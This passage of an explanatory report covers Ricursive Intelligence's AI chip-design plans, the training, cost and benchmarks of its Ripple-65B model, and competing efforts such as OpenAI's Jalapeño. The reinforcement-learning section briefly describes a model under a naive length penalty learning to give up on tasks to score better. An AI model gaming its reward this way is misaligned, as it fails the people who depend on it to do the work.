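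The 2026 results support Mirhoseini's claim that language models need exact tools to work with. They give less support to the idea that those tools must be new or that the model must be specially trained. Ouyang and colleagues used a small general model, a commercial program and a library of advice to match an engineer's performance. A rival with access to the same program could do the same, so Ricursive's advantage would have to come from faster or better tools.

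### Secret designs and synthetic data

A company's RTL and layouts are among its most valuable secrets, and the factory's process files come with strict licences. Public collections of RTL contain tens of thousands of files, but finished layouts are much scarcer. The same few open designs recur throughout this research. NVDLA and AES encryption circuits appear in four of the 2026 studies above. This scarcity probably also explains why models are better at textbook material than at tool commands.

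An agent has to read a customer's reports to do its work, and the customer can limit the risk by running the model on its own computers. Training a shared model on the customer's design is riskier, because the model might later reproduce part of it for a competitor. Goldie's refusal to train on customers' designs avoids that risk, but it also excludes the data most like the company's future work. A separate library of lessons for each customer, similar to the advice that Ouyang and colleagues' agents write between rounds, could recover some of the benefit without mixing customers' data.

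Goldie expects synthetic data to provide "orders and orders of magnitude more" examples than any customer could. She and Mirhoseini worked on synthetic data for programming tasks at Anthropic and Google. Goldie did not describe how Ricursive generates or checks its circuits, but several established methods exist.

The simplest way to get more training examples is to write a program that produces RTL for a whole family of designs. NVDLA, for instance, comes in a small configuration with 270,000 cells and a large one with 1.48 million. Changing the clock speed or floorplan gives more examples. The circuits are realistic, but they resemble one another, so a model trained on a thousand versions of one accelerator may learn little about processors.

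A second method builds a random netlist with the same statistics as real ones. The best-known statistic is Rent's rule, named after an IBM engineer who noticed the pattern around 1960:

wires leaving a group of g gates = t × gᵖ

Here t is the average number of connections per gate, and p is usually between about 0.5 and 0.8 for real logic. With t = 4 and p = 0.6, a group of 1,000 gates has about 250 wires leaving it. With p = 0.75 it has about 710, and the layout is much harder to route. The generator also has to avoid loops of gates with no register in them and redundant logic that a synthesis tool would delete.

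A generator can also start from the layout, scattering components over a canvas and then connecting mostly those that are close together. This produces a netlist and a good layout for it, which a placement model can learn from. But real circuits also have long connections that no layout can avoid. If the generator leaves these out, the model trains on problems that are too easy.

Researchers can create RTL repair problems by inserting a fault into a working module and keeping the original as the solution. One public set in Liu and colleagues' survey contains 178 faulty variants. A simulator can check each repair automatically, which makes such problems easy to produce in bulk. However, inserted faults tend to be small and local, and they prepare an agent poorly for bugs caused by a misunderstanding between two teams.

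A team can check whether synthetic circuits are realistic by comparing them with real designs on statistics such as the number of connections per net, the number of gates between registers and the sizes of the macros. It should then run both sets through the same tools and compare congestion, timing and power, because two netlists with similar statistics can still behave differently in layout. The most convincing test is to train one model on synthetic circuits and another on real ones, then compare their performance on real designs that were in neither training set.

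A poor match does the most harm when a customer's chip is unusual. Gu and colleagues' formula was fitted to designs with at most 250 memory blocks. On a design with 660, it selected a change that made the circuit slower, and nothing in its output indicated that the design was outside the range of its training data. Generating more circuits with 250 memory blocks or fewer would not have fixed this. Ricursive therefore needs some real designs for testing, even if it never trains on them, and customers would have to agree to that use too.

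## Ripple-65B, the language model Ricursive released

Ricursive released Ripple-65B Preview as an open-weight model on November 4, 2026. It is a general-purpose variant of the language model in the company's chip design platform. Ricursive trained it from scratch and promotes it mainly for agentic coding, in which a model runs commands and edits files until it has finished a task.

Ripple has 65 billion parameters and was trained on 12 trillion tokens of text and code. It can process up to 1 million tokens at once. That is enough to fit a processor core with 19,000 lines of RTL several times over, but not the netlist of a block with a million cells. Ricursive released the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to TrustList's *Ripple-65B Preview* (2026), so other companies may modify the model and sell products built on it.

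### Why Ripple is a dense model

Ripple is a Transformer, the standard design for language models, and consists of a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step lets every token draw on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then processes each token separately. Most recent large open-weight models split the feed-forward step among many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, lets a model store a lot of knowledge while using little computation per token. Beam, a rival model from the start-up Reflection AI, uses only 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token, as Marshall (2026) reports in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*.

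Ripple is dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token, so each token takes about 2.8 times as much computation as in Beam. Training also takes more computation as a result. Trinity Large, an open model from Arcee, has 13 billion active parameters and trained on 17 trillion tokens, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Ripple trained on fewer tokens but needed about 3.5 times as much computation.

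In return, Ricursive got a model that is much simpler to train. The experts in a large mixture usually sit on different GPUs, so tokens have to move between them, and some experts can be overloaded while others are idle. Ricursive avoided these problems and ran its GPUs at 40 percent of their theoretical maximum speed, a respectable figure, without writing special GPU code or using low-precision arithmetic. For a small company, the engineering time saved may have been worth more than the extra computing.

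A dense model of this size is also easier to host. O’Shei (2026) argues in *Dense 65B models challenge MoE on agentic coding* that the design matters more than the benchmark score, because a mixture of experts must keep hundreds of billions of mostly idle parameters in memory. At 16 bits per parameter, Ripple takes 130 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 1,000 for Beam. Ricursive also offers a compressed copy at roughly 4 bits per parameter that takes about 33 gigabytes plus some overhead.

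Ricursive says that Ripple suits small machines such as Nvidia's DGX Spark, which has plenty of computing power but low memory bandwidth. Ripple's main advantage on the DGX Spark is that it fits in the machine's 128 gigabytes of memory. The low bandwidth is a handicap, because Ripple is a dense model and the machine has to read all of its parameters to generate each token. The DGX Spark reads about 273 gigabytes per second, so it can generate at most about eight tokens per second for a single user with the compressed copy. With a mixture-of-experts model that had 17 billion active parameters, the machine would read about a quarter as much per token, but the model would not fit in memory if it had 594 billion parameters in total.

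### Depth and attention

Ripple has 80 layers and represents each token as a list of 5,120 numbers between layers. Meta's Llama 3 70B, a dense model from 2024, also has 80 layers but uses 8,192 numbers per token. Each layer works on the results of the one before, so a deep model can carry out more steps in sequence before it produces a token, which should help with reasoning. The drawback is that GPUs cannot process the layers at the same time.

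Only the list between the layers is narrow. By a common rule of thumb, a Transformer has about 12 × width² parameters per layer, which gives

12 × 5,120² × 80 ≈ 25 billion

Ripple has more than twice as many parameters, so its layers must be unusually wide inside. Some of the extra parameters are in the attention heads, each of which detects a different kind of relationship between tokens. One head might link a variable to the line that defines it, while another might link a closing bracket to its opening one. Ricursive gave Ripple more heads than usual to improve its reasoning.

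More heads require more computation. To compensate, Ricursive increased the proportion of sliding-window layers, in which each token can draw only on the most recent tokens, and shortened their windows. Most layers are of this kind. The rest are global layers, in which each token can draw on all earlier ones, so information from far back in the text can still reach it. For a text of 1 million tokens, a global layer makes about 500 billion comparisons per head, while a layer with a window of 1,000 tokens makes about 1 billion.

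The global layers also have no position encoding. Many models rotate the numbers for each token by an angle that depends on its position, so that attention can take distance into account. A model trained on short texts can then do badly on long ones, because long texts produce angles that did not occur in training. Like Trinity, Ripple leaves the rotation out of its global layers, where the distances are greatest, and gets information about word order mainly from the sliding-window layers.

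Ricursive took three other changes from published research. Gated attention multiplies each head's output by a factor between 0 and 1, so the model can suppress output that isn't useful. Value residuals give later layers direct access to information that the first layer extracted from each token, which would otherwise fade from layer to layer. Activation clipping limits the numbers inside the feed-forward step, because a few extremely large values can destabilise training.

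### Testing changes on small models

Ricursive chose most of these features by testing them on a "ladder" of small models of increasing size. At Ripple's ratio of about 185 training tokens per parameter, training a model with 4 billion parameters would take only about 1/264 as much computation as training Ripple itself. The company started from the ladder that the Allen Institute for AI had built for its open Olmo 3 models.

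| Ladder version | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Formulas from the Chinese company StepFun for the amount of text per training update and the size of each update | Kept |
| 1.1 | Width, depth and other dimensions that grow smoothly with model size | Kept |
| 1.2 | Rescaling the numbers before each step as well as after it | Kept; no effect in small models, but a gain from 4 billion parameters |
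| 1.3 | Gated attention | Kept |
| 1.4 | Two parallel streams of information between layers | Dropped; a gain in smaller models, but none at 4 billion parameters |
| 1.5 | No position encoding in global layers, and updates that shrink to zero by the end of training | Kept |
| 1.6 | Value residuals | Kept |
| Final | Ricursive's own dataset, with much more code | Kept |

The main risk of this method is that a change can behave differently as models grow, as happened with versions 1.2 and 1.4. Ricursive caught both cases by testing at 4 billion parameters, but Ripple is 16 times that size, and some of the changes Ricursive kept may have stopped helping at the larger size.

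According to Ricursive, the final recipe matches the Olmo 3 ladder on code with up to 16 times less computation at 4 billion parameters. The comparison uses cross-entropy, which measures how well a model predicts the next token:

cross-entropy = average of −ln(probability given to the correct token)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 50 percent scores 0.69, and one that gives it 80 percent scores 0.22. Ricursive measured this score on a collection of code, so the result may not carry over to predicting other text or to completing tasks.

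The 16-fold saving also includes the effect of switching to a dataset with more code, so it can't be credited to the architecture alone. A model trained on more code gets better at predicting code whatever its architecture, and if the total number of tokens stays the same, it is trained on less of everything else. Ricursive expects the saving to grow with scale because the gap between the two recipes widened as computation increased, but this is an extrapolation from much smaller models.

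### Synthetic tasks and 1.4 million attempts

After pre-training, Ricursive used two more stages of training to teach the model to complete tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated examples of good work. Then, in reinforcement learning, it attempted long tasks in simulated environments and received a reward when it succeeded. Ricursive generated its own data for both stages instead of buying any. It filtered out poor examples and measured which skills the remaining ones covered.

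Ricursive matched the difficulty of the tasks to the model's ability and added harder ones as it improved. This makes each attempt more informative, because a model learns from the difference between attempts that succeed and attempts that fail. If the model succeeds at a task half the time, eight attempts will include both successes and failures in 99 percent of cases. If it succeeds only 1 percent of the time, this happens in about 8 percent of cases, and most of the computing is wasted.

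The copy of the model that makes the attempts can differ slightly from the copy in training, for example because it is a few updates older. Ricursive corrects for this with truncated importance sampling, which gives each choice the weight

weight = min( probability in the trained copy ÷ probability in the copy that made the attempt, C )

If a command has a probability of 2 percent in the older copy and 10 percent in the newer one, the ratio is 5. With a limit C of 2, the command is weighted by 2 instead of 5. Like the clipping in AlphaChip's training, the limit prevents a few unusual choices from dominating an update.

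Ricursive also reduces the reward in proportion to the length of the attempt, so that the model doesn't waste tokens. Reflection AI penalised length too, and its chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, told Marshall that a model under a naive penalty "will just learn to not solve the task". Suppose success earns 1 point and every thousand tokens deducts 0.01, so that an attempt of 40,000 tokens loses 0.4 points. A model that succeeds 90 percent of the time then averages 0.5 points per attempt, but one that succeeds 10 percent of the time loses an average of 0.3 and does better by giving up at once. Choosing tasks within the model's ability makes it less likely to give up.

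Ripple reached its final score after 1.4 million attempts, or rollouts. Reflection AI used more than 100 million for Beam, about 70 times as many. Inkling, a model from the American company Thinking Machines, took over 30 million, according to noze's *Inkling*. The gap probably overstates the difference in efficiency. Ricursive credits part of its success to a strong model at the end of fine-tuning, so some of the learning took place before the count began. Attempts also vary in length, and Reflection AI also trained Beam to finish tasks in few tokens.

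### What the training cost

Ricursive puts the full research and development cost of Ripple at $32 million, including experiments, synthetic data, debugging and the final training runs. A rough calculation supports a figure of this size. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Two are for the multiplication and addition that produce a prediction, and four are for working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. For pre-training, that gives

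6 × 65 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations

Ricursive trained the model on Nvidia hardware but does not name the processor. An H100, a common Nvidia GPU for AI, can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 40 percent utilisation, it completes 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations per hour, so pre-training would take about 3.3 million GPU-hours. A cluster of 2,000 H100s could finish in 68 days. At an assumed rental price of $2 to $3 per GPU-hour, the run would cost between $6.5 million and $10 million. Newer GPUs need fewer hours but cost more per hour, so the total would probably be similar.

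The final pre-training run thus accounts for about 20 to 30 percent of the $32 million. Reinforcement learning probably cost much less. Even if each of the 1.4 million attempts had used 100,000 tokens, the total would have been 140 billion, a little over 1 percent of the number used in pre-training. The two together leave more than $20 million for experiments, data, failed runs and everything else, which is plausible for a company that had never trained a language model of this size. Ricursive's list of what the $32 million covers doesn't mention salaries, so the full cost may have been higher.

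The claim that Ripple cost a tenth as much as the previous leader is weaker. Ricursive bases it on reports that Reflection AI committed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for computing, and that Beam took four weeks to pre-train and four more to post-train. Two months at that rate comes to $300 million, 9.4 times Ripple's total. But the SpaceX contract runs through 2029, as Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*, and Reflection AI can use the computers for many projects besides Beam.

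Counting GPUs gives a lower estimate. Reflection AI used 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs for the four weeks of reinforcement learning. If it used as many for pre-training, the two stages took 14 million GPU-hours, which would cost $56 million to $85 million at an assumed $4 to $6 per hour. Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*, puts the number at only "several thousand" GPUs over two months, which would lower the estimate. But the estimate leaves out Reflection AI's earlier experiments and the hundreds of thousands of ordinary processor cores that ran its practice environments, whereas Ricursive's $32 million includes its experiments. Ripple probably cost less than Beam, but the evidence supports a factor of two or three about as well as a factor of ten.

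### Benchmark results and ranking

Ripple's best result is on TerminalBench 2.1, which measures the percentage of tasks an agent completes on a computer's command line. Ricursive compared Ripple with four other American open-weight models.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Parameters used per token (billions) | TerminalBench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripple-65B Preview | 65 | 65 | 80.52 |
| Reflection Beam | 501 | 23 | 80.1 |
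| Meta Muse Spark Open | 816 | 42 | 76.4 |
| Thinking Machines Inkling | 975 | – | 63.8 |
| Nvidia Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 | – | 56.4 |

Ripple and Beam are effectively tied. The previous version of the test, TerminalBench 2.0, had 89 tasks. In a test of that size, each task is worth 1.1 points, so a 0.4-point lead is less than half a task. More impressively, Ripple matched Beam with about an eighth of the parameters and beat Muse Spark Open with a twelfth, though it uses more computation per token than either.

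Ricursive claims first place only among American models. Marshall notes that Beam and Muse Spark Open both trail the best Chinese models on this test. Ripple is only 0.4 points ahead of Beam, so it very likely trails the Chinese models too.

TerminalBench 2.1 is also getting old. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, lists it among the legacy evaluations on its methods page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The company's main index now uses version 4.0, which is much harder. Thinking Machines' newer model, Inkling 2 Small, completes 13 percent of the tasks in version 4.0, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on a medium setting completes 30 percent. Scores around 80 on the older version are therefore weak evidence of how Ripple would do on the kind of work that leading models still fail at.

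Ripple trails Inkling 2 Small on benchmarks outside agentic coding, according to Le Fil IA's *Ripple-65B Preview* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in The Decoder that gives no scores. The emphasis on code in Ripple's training data may be part of the reason. Inkling 2 Small is also much larger, with 594 billion parameters, although it uses only 17 billion per token.

Inkling 2 Small also does better in the overall rankings. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026), published the day after Ripple's release, gives the model 31 points on the company's index, which combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Thinking Machines had not yet released the model's weights, but Artificial Analysis wrote that releasing them would make it the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China. Ripple must therefore have scored lower or not yet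 been on the index. Ripple's overall rank in December 2026 is unclear, but there is no good evidence that it led American open-weight models on anything broader than TerminalBench 2.1.

Both companies were well behind the leaders. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version of the index in late October, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had also yet to be released, scored 46 points, and the best closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58.

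Ripple's price per token is low. OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, lists it at $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, compared with $1.25 and $4.25 for Muse Spark Open. Inkling 2 Small costs $0.30 and $1.00. The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens a model uses, so a model with a higher price per token can still cost less per task if it uses fewer of them. Inkling 2 Small averages about 150,000 output tokens per task on the index.

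### Ripple and chip design

Ricursive's announcement includes no measurements of how well the internal variant writes RTL, repairs timing or runs layout tools. Two weeks later, OpenAI did publish results for circuits that its models had improved in its own chip.

TerminalBench is relevant to chip design because engineers run most chip design tools through scripts and commands. But a model that handles an ordinary command line well may not handle specialised tools well, and general models often get those tools' commands slightly wrong. Training on the right manuals and scripts might prevent these errors, and Ricursive's internal variant may have had such training. However, giving a general model written instructions also helps a great deal.

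A test of whether Ricursive needs its own model should use the same agents, tools and instructions, and change only the model. It should compare the internal variant, the public version of Ripple and a leading general model on timing, power and area after routing. Outsiders can already run this test with the public version, but only Ricursive can test the internal one.

A model of Ripple's size can run on a few GPUs at a customer's site, so the customer's designs never have to leave the premises. Ricursive could do the same with another company's open-weight model, but owning Ripple gives it more control over the model's training and future versions.

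The release also shows that Ricursive can fit a model to the hardware it runs on, which is half of its plan to design chips and AI models together. So far it has done this only with Nvidia's chips, and none of Ripple's efficiency comes from a chip Ricursive designed.

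## Ricursive's customers, product plans and competitors

Ricursive plans to sell faster design to existing chipmakers, then to design whole chips for companies that have no design team, and eventually to build its own chips for its own models. By early December 2026, it had released Ripple-65B but had not named a customer, put a chip design product on general sale or announced a tape-out. Some competitors had publicly shown more progress. OpenAI, for example, had measured the performance of a manufactured chip that its models helped to design.

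### The three phases

In the January 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, Mirhoseini said the first customers would be companies that already design chips, such as Nvidia, AMD, Arm and MediaTek. They would keep their engineers and use Ricursive's software to shorten their projects. They would be demanding customers because they can compare every AI-generated layout with one of their own, as the TPU team did with AlphaChip.

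In the second phase, Ricursive wants to serve any company whose workload is large enough to benefit from a custom chip, even if the company employs no chip designers. According to *Ricursive Intelligence*, a short page on the site of its investor Sequoia Capital, the customer would choose, for example, between a faster chip and one that uses less power, and Ricursive would deliver a "ready-to-build chip design".

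Goldie described the last phase when the company announced its $300 million round. If Ricursive can design chips quickly, she asked, "Why not build our own chips? Why not train our own models?" Hawley (2026), in *Ricursive Intelligence Secures $4B Valuation for AI-Driven Chip Design*, reports that she added that the company could then develop its chips and models together. With Ripple, Ricursive has already started on the models.

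The later phases could conflict with the first. In the first phase, Ricursive is a supplier to Nvidia instead of a competitor because it builds tools and not chips, as TechCrunch reported in February 2026. But a chip that Ricursive designs for an AI company would replace GPUs the company might otherwise have bought from Nvidia, which is also one of Ricursive's investors. If Ricursive made its own chips, it would compete directly with the chipmakers whose designs it hopes to work on first.

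### From fabless to designless

Goldie and Mirhoseini call their second phase "designless", by analogy with "fabless". A fab is a chip factory, and people in the industry once thought every serious chipmaker needed one. Then the Taiwanese company TSMC began to manufacture chips for anyone with a design, and fabless companies such as Nvidia grew to be worth trillions of dollars. A designless company would outsource its chip design as well as the manufacturing.

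The comparison with fabless companies is imperfect because a designless company's order would be harder to check. A fabless company sends its factory an exact drawing, which a program can check against the factory's rules. If the chip then fails, the two sides can probably work out whether the design or the manufacturing was at fault. A designless company would supply a workload and some preferences. No program can check whether the resulting chip meets the customer's needs, so someone on the customer's side still has to understand the specification well enough to approve it. The contract would also have to settle who pays for a respin, which most chips now need.

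TSMC's customers also trust it partly because it doesn't sell chips of its own. Ricursive would give up that advantage in its third phase.

Broadcom and Marvell already provide part of the designless model by helping other companies turn their plans into custom chips. Compared with these services, Ricursive would offer lower costs, shorter projects and less need for experts on the customer's side. Architect Labs, another Californian start-up, wants to displace Broadcom and Marvell. Dina (2026), in *Architect Labs raises $24M for AI custom chip design*, reports that Architect Labs, like Ricursive, calls its goal a "designless" industry and compares itself to TSMC. One of its backers is Google's Jeff Dean, who worked with Goldie and Mirhoseini on AlphaChip and helped write their reply to its critics.

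### When a custom chip repays its design cost

A company that runs AI models can estimate whether it spends enough on computing to justify its own chip. Suppose the custom chip does k times as much work per dollar as the chips on sale, counting hardware, electricity and buildings but leaving out the cost of design. The company then saves a fraction 1 − 1/k of its spending, and it recovers the design cost if

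yearly spending = design cost ÷ (years of use × (1 − 1/k))

For example, a chip that costs $300 million to design, does twice as much work per dollar and stays in use for three years breaks even at $300 million ÷ (3 × 0.5) = $200 million a year. The table gives the threshold for other cases, also assuming three years of use. Its design costs are the top of SemiAnalysis' range for start-ups on a 7 nm process, a middle value, and IBS's estimate for 2 nm.

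| Design cost | 1.25 times the work per dollar | 2 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75 million | $125 million a year | $50 million | $28 million |
| $300 million | $500 million a year | $200 million | $111 million |
| $725 million | $1,208 million a year | $483 million | $269 million |

These sums leave out interest and the risk of failure. If half of such projects failed, the thresholds would double.

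The last column shows the improvement Goldie hopes for. She told TechCrunch that an architecture made for one particular model could achieve "almost a 10x improvement in performance per total cost of ownership". But AI companies replace their models often, so a chip that fits only one model may not be useful for long. If the design costs $300 million, a chip that is ten times better but useful for only one year needs spending of $333 million a year to break even, compared with $200 million a year for a chip that is twice as good and lasts three years.

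Public evidence on the size of the gain is scarce, and the best of it comes from Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, which runs language models but does not train them. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) found that the chip produces about as many tokens per dollar as Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin. That makes k about 1, and at exactly 1 a chip never repays the cost of its design. However, the Vera Rubin results used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens at a time for the large model to check, and Jalapeño's did not. Shan and colleagues estimate that speculative decoding cuts the cost per token by a factor of three to five. If Jalapeño gained as much from it, k would be between 3 and 5, still well short of 10. Part of that gain would come from paying Broadcom's profit margin instead of Nvidia's higher one, rather than from a better design.

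Rival chips also improve while a company waits for its own. Shan and colleagues put Vera Rubin's throughput per megawatt at 5.4 times that of the GB200, the Nvidia system before it. Suppose a planned chip would do three times as much work per dollar as today's GPUs, but by the time it arrives, new GPUs do twice as much per dollar as today's. The chip's advantage then shrinks to 1.5 times, the saving falls from 67 to 33 percent, and the spending needed to break even doubles. For many customers, finishing a chip sooner may therefore be worth more than lowering its design cost.

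Better design tools can lower the thresholds, but a company still has to pay the factory. On IBS's breakdown, halving every design cost except software would cut the total by 28 percent, lowering the $200 million threshold to about $144 million. Cognichip, a start-up that sells AI for chip design, puts the cost of a tape-out on an advanced process at $40 million to $100 million. Even if design were free, the threshold for a chip twice as good as its rivals, with one $40 million tape-out, would be about $27 million a year in computing spending. A respin at the same price would raise the threshold to $53 million.

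The calculation doesn't apply to every chip Ricursive has in mind. Goldie also mentioned hearing aids, headsets and chips in space, where an ordinary chip may use too much power or respond too slowly for the product to work. In those cases, sales of the product have to cover the cost of the custom chip.

### What Ricursive promised and what it has announced

In the January interview, Goldie said the founders hoped to release their first product and have strong commercial partnerships within a year. Mirhoseini added that they would offer the product broadly to chip designers, beyond their first partners. She said it would speed up the slowest parts of chip design and cover more of the process than existing products do.

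Ripple-65B Preview is broadly available, but it is a general-purpose language model, so it isn't the product Mirhoseini described. In its announcement of the model, Ricursive Intelligence refers to its chip design platform as something it already uses, but gives no price or release date for the platform and names no outside users. The company's profile for the 2026 Design Automation Conference, where chip designers look at new tools, lists Ricursive Intelligence's papers, investors and former employers but no product or customer.

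Ricursive has no publicly known partnerships. The founders told TechCrunch in February that every big chipmaker had contacted them, but they would not name their early customers. MediaTek's use of Google's AlphaChip doesn't make it a Ricursive customer.

The founders still had about a month left when December began, and the silence is weak evidence that nothing is happening. Chipmakers rarely discuss unfinished designs. Goldie and colleagues could not publish the number of AlphaChip layouts in Google's Trillium chip until about two years after its tape-out. Chipmakers are also slow to adopt new tools. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a survey of AI chip design from a Chinese technology site, describes a typical trial in which fewer than ten engineers share four or five licences for 12 to 18 months before the company decides whether to buy more. A customer that began such a trial when Ricursive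 raised its $300 million would not finish before January 2027.

Other young companies, however, have customers that publicly acknowledge using them. Evertiq's *Rambus, ChipAgents to accelerate chip design with agentic AI* (2026) reports that ChipAgents, whose agents write and check RTL inside a customer's existing tools, won a companywide contract with the chip company Rambus in October. Huxiu says that more than 120 semiconductor companies have deployed ChipAgents' software, including MediaTek and Micron, which have also invested in the company. So one of Ricursive's four example customers is already paying a competitor, although it could easily use both.

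### The established toolmakers

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens receive more than 90 percent of global spending on EDA tools, according to Huxiu. They have sold AI features for years. Synopsys introduced DSO.ai in 2020, and Cadence followed with Cerebrus in 2021. Both products run existing layout tools many times with different settings, using reinforcement learning to find those that give the best power, performance and area. Neither product changes the underlying tools, which limits the possible gain but makes it easy for engineers to adopt. Synopsys announced in 2023 that customers had completed 100 commercial tape-outs with DSO.ai.

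Vendors are now connecting language models to these products. In February 2026, Siemens released a toolkit that lets coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor use its verification software to write RTL, plan tests and find bugs. On September 30, OpenAI and Synopsys announced that they would develop GPT-Synopsys, a model trained to operate Synopsys' tools, interpret their output and keep revising a design to meet its targets. The companies plan to sell the model, computing and tool licences as one package and share the revenue.

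This is close to Ricursive's outer loop, with the standard commercial tools inside it. The main disadvantage is that the model has to wait for these slow tools, but chipmakers already accept their measurements. Huxiu expects the partnership to put heavy pressure on any company that trains its own model for chip design, as Ricursive does. OpenAI and Synopsys have begun early technical work with customers but haven't published results that can be compared with Ricursive's.

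This market appears to be lucrative. According to experts Huxiu interviewed, the chipmaker Analog Devices pays ChipAgents a fixed $5 million a year plus a fee for tokens. They expect the token fee to grow from under $5 million to around $20 million, which would make the total about the same as what Analog Devices pays one of the large EDA companies.

### Jalapeño: nine months to tape-out

Jalapeño is the strongest evidence so far that AI can help deliver a leading-edge chip quickly, but it is hard to say how much AI contributed. OpenAI (2026) reports that the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and believes this is the fastest development of any high-performance custom chip. A new ASIC usually takes 18 to 24 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*.

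The development time depends heavily on the start date. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months, from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team, to the tape-out in November 2025. The nine-month figure implies that the initial design began around February 2025, when the team had already been together for months and had probably settled some of the architecture.

Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom contributed specialist knowledge. Broadcom turned the design into a manufacturable chip and supplied networking technology. Broadcom also reuses much of its logic from one customer's chip to the next, which Tom's Hardware regards as another way to shorten a project. OpenAI's models explored alternative implementations, shortened the rounds of design and verification, and improved the arithmetic circuits.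 OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI reduced the area of the matrix engine by 10 percent and of the vector units by 8 percent, with better timing and power. These savings in silicon are useful, but they don't measure how many months the AI saved. Sign-off used the standard commercial tools.

Engineers have tested Jalapeño more thoroughly than any of the other recent AI-assisted designs, because factory-made samples exist. In OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as Nvidia's GB200 or GB300 on three open-weight models. Shan and colleagues watched benchmark runs in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied the figures, and the tests used short, single exchanges instead of long agent tasks. They consider Nvidia's Rubin a fairer comparison because it uses the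 same generation of memory as Jalapeño. Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt than the best published Rubin results.

Work on Jalapeño continued long after tape-out. By August 2026, the team had spent three months testing real chips, so the first samples must have arrived about six months after tape-out. A revised version, with roughly 25 percent better performance per watt, was then in the factory. OpenAI plans to start using the chip by the end of 2026, but Shan and colleagues expect most production to come late in 2027.

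### Redwood, Cognichip and Frostbite

Architect Labs tried a more radical approach with Redwood, a chip that runs AI models in robots and drones. Two human architects wrote the specification, and the company's AI system then wrote all the RTL, the tests, the firmware and the programs that run on the chip. Architect Labs announced in August 2026 that the system had designed and verified Redwood in under two weeks.

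Experts told Huxiu that writing and verifying RTL takes 12 to 14 months of a typical two-year project for a complex chip. If an AI could do this in two weeks, the project would shrink to about a year. Redwood doesn't show that an AI can do this for a complex chip, since its two weeks covered no physical design or sign-off, and a chip for small devices is likely to be simpler than one for a data centre.

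The evidence that Redwood works is better than for most AI-written designs. Architect Labs loaded the design onto an FPGA, where it ran at 250 megahertz and generated text with open-weight language models. A serious arithmetic error would probably have garbled the text. The company says the first version it moved to the FPGA had no bugs. Redwood's tests also covered more than 95 percent of the code and of the listed situations, but that alone would mean little, because the same system wrote both the design and the tests.

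The performance claim for Redwood is less well supported. Architect Labs projects that the chip would be 3.4 times as efficient as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano if made on Samsung's 8 nm process. This compares measurements of a finished Jetson with a figure for Redwood calculated from FPGA measurements, and Redwood's real layout could turn out slower or larger.

Cognichip has shown less hardware, but it has named some of its customers. It launched its design system, ACI Enterprise, in September 2026 with the chipmakers Renesas and SiTime among its users. In a test at a large fabless company, one engineer used the system to turn a 55-page specification into verified and optimised RTL in a few days. Cognichip says a full team would normally need four to five months. Saving four and a half months would shorten a two-year project by about 19 percent if nothing else changed.

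Cognichip's approach to data is also close to Ricursive's. Stelios Diamantidis, Cognichip's chief product officer, says in Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times* that the company has collected over ten million training samples, some designed by its staff and others synthetic. Engineers still choose among the architectures the system proposes. Diamantidis wants them to leave verification to the system, which would save the most time but require a great deal of trust.

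Frostbite is a processor with a new architecture that a start-up's AI agents designed from scratch. In *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, Downing (2026) reports that it had 4.59 times the performance per watt of an in-order core, a simple processor that executes instructions in sequence. On the 15 workloads that AI had not tuned for Frostbite, the figure was 3.83 times. Both results come from tests before manufacture, and the comparison with a simple core doesn't show how Frostbite would compare with the fast processors in servers and laptops.

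| Effort | Stages covered | Human input | Time taken | How tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools from Synopsys and Cadence | Mainly synthesis and layout | Engineers set targets and review results | Depends on the project | Manufactured silicon |
| Jalapeño (OpenAI and Broadcom) | Architecture to tape-out | Engineering teams at both companies | 9 months, or about 16 from first hiring | Manufactured silicon |
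| Redwood (Architect Labs) | Specification to verified RTL, plus firmware | Two architects | Under 2 weeks | FPGA; efficiency on 8 nm is a projection |
| ACI Enterprise (Cognichip) | Specification to verified, optimised RTL | One engineer in the published test | A few days | Verification software; also produces FPGA designs |
| Frostbite | Processor architecture and design | – | – | Tests before manufacture |
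| Ricursive's platform | Planned: the whole process | Planned: customer chooses trade-offs | Goal: weeks | No public design |

The shortest times in the table are for the efforts that stop at the earliest stage of the design process. Architect Labs and Cognichip work mostly on RTL, while AlphaChip and the timing papers by Ricursive's staff concern physical design. The three companies could therefore complement one another for a while, but all of them want to extend their systems to the rest of the process.

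### Whether a specialised company can compete

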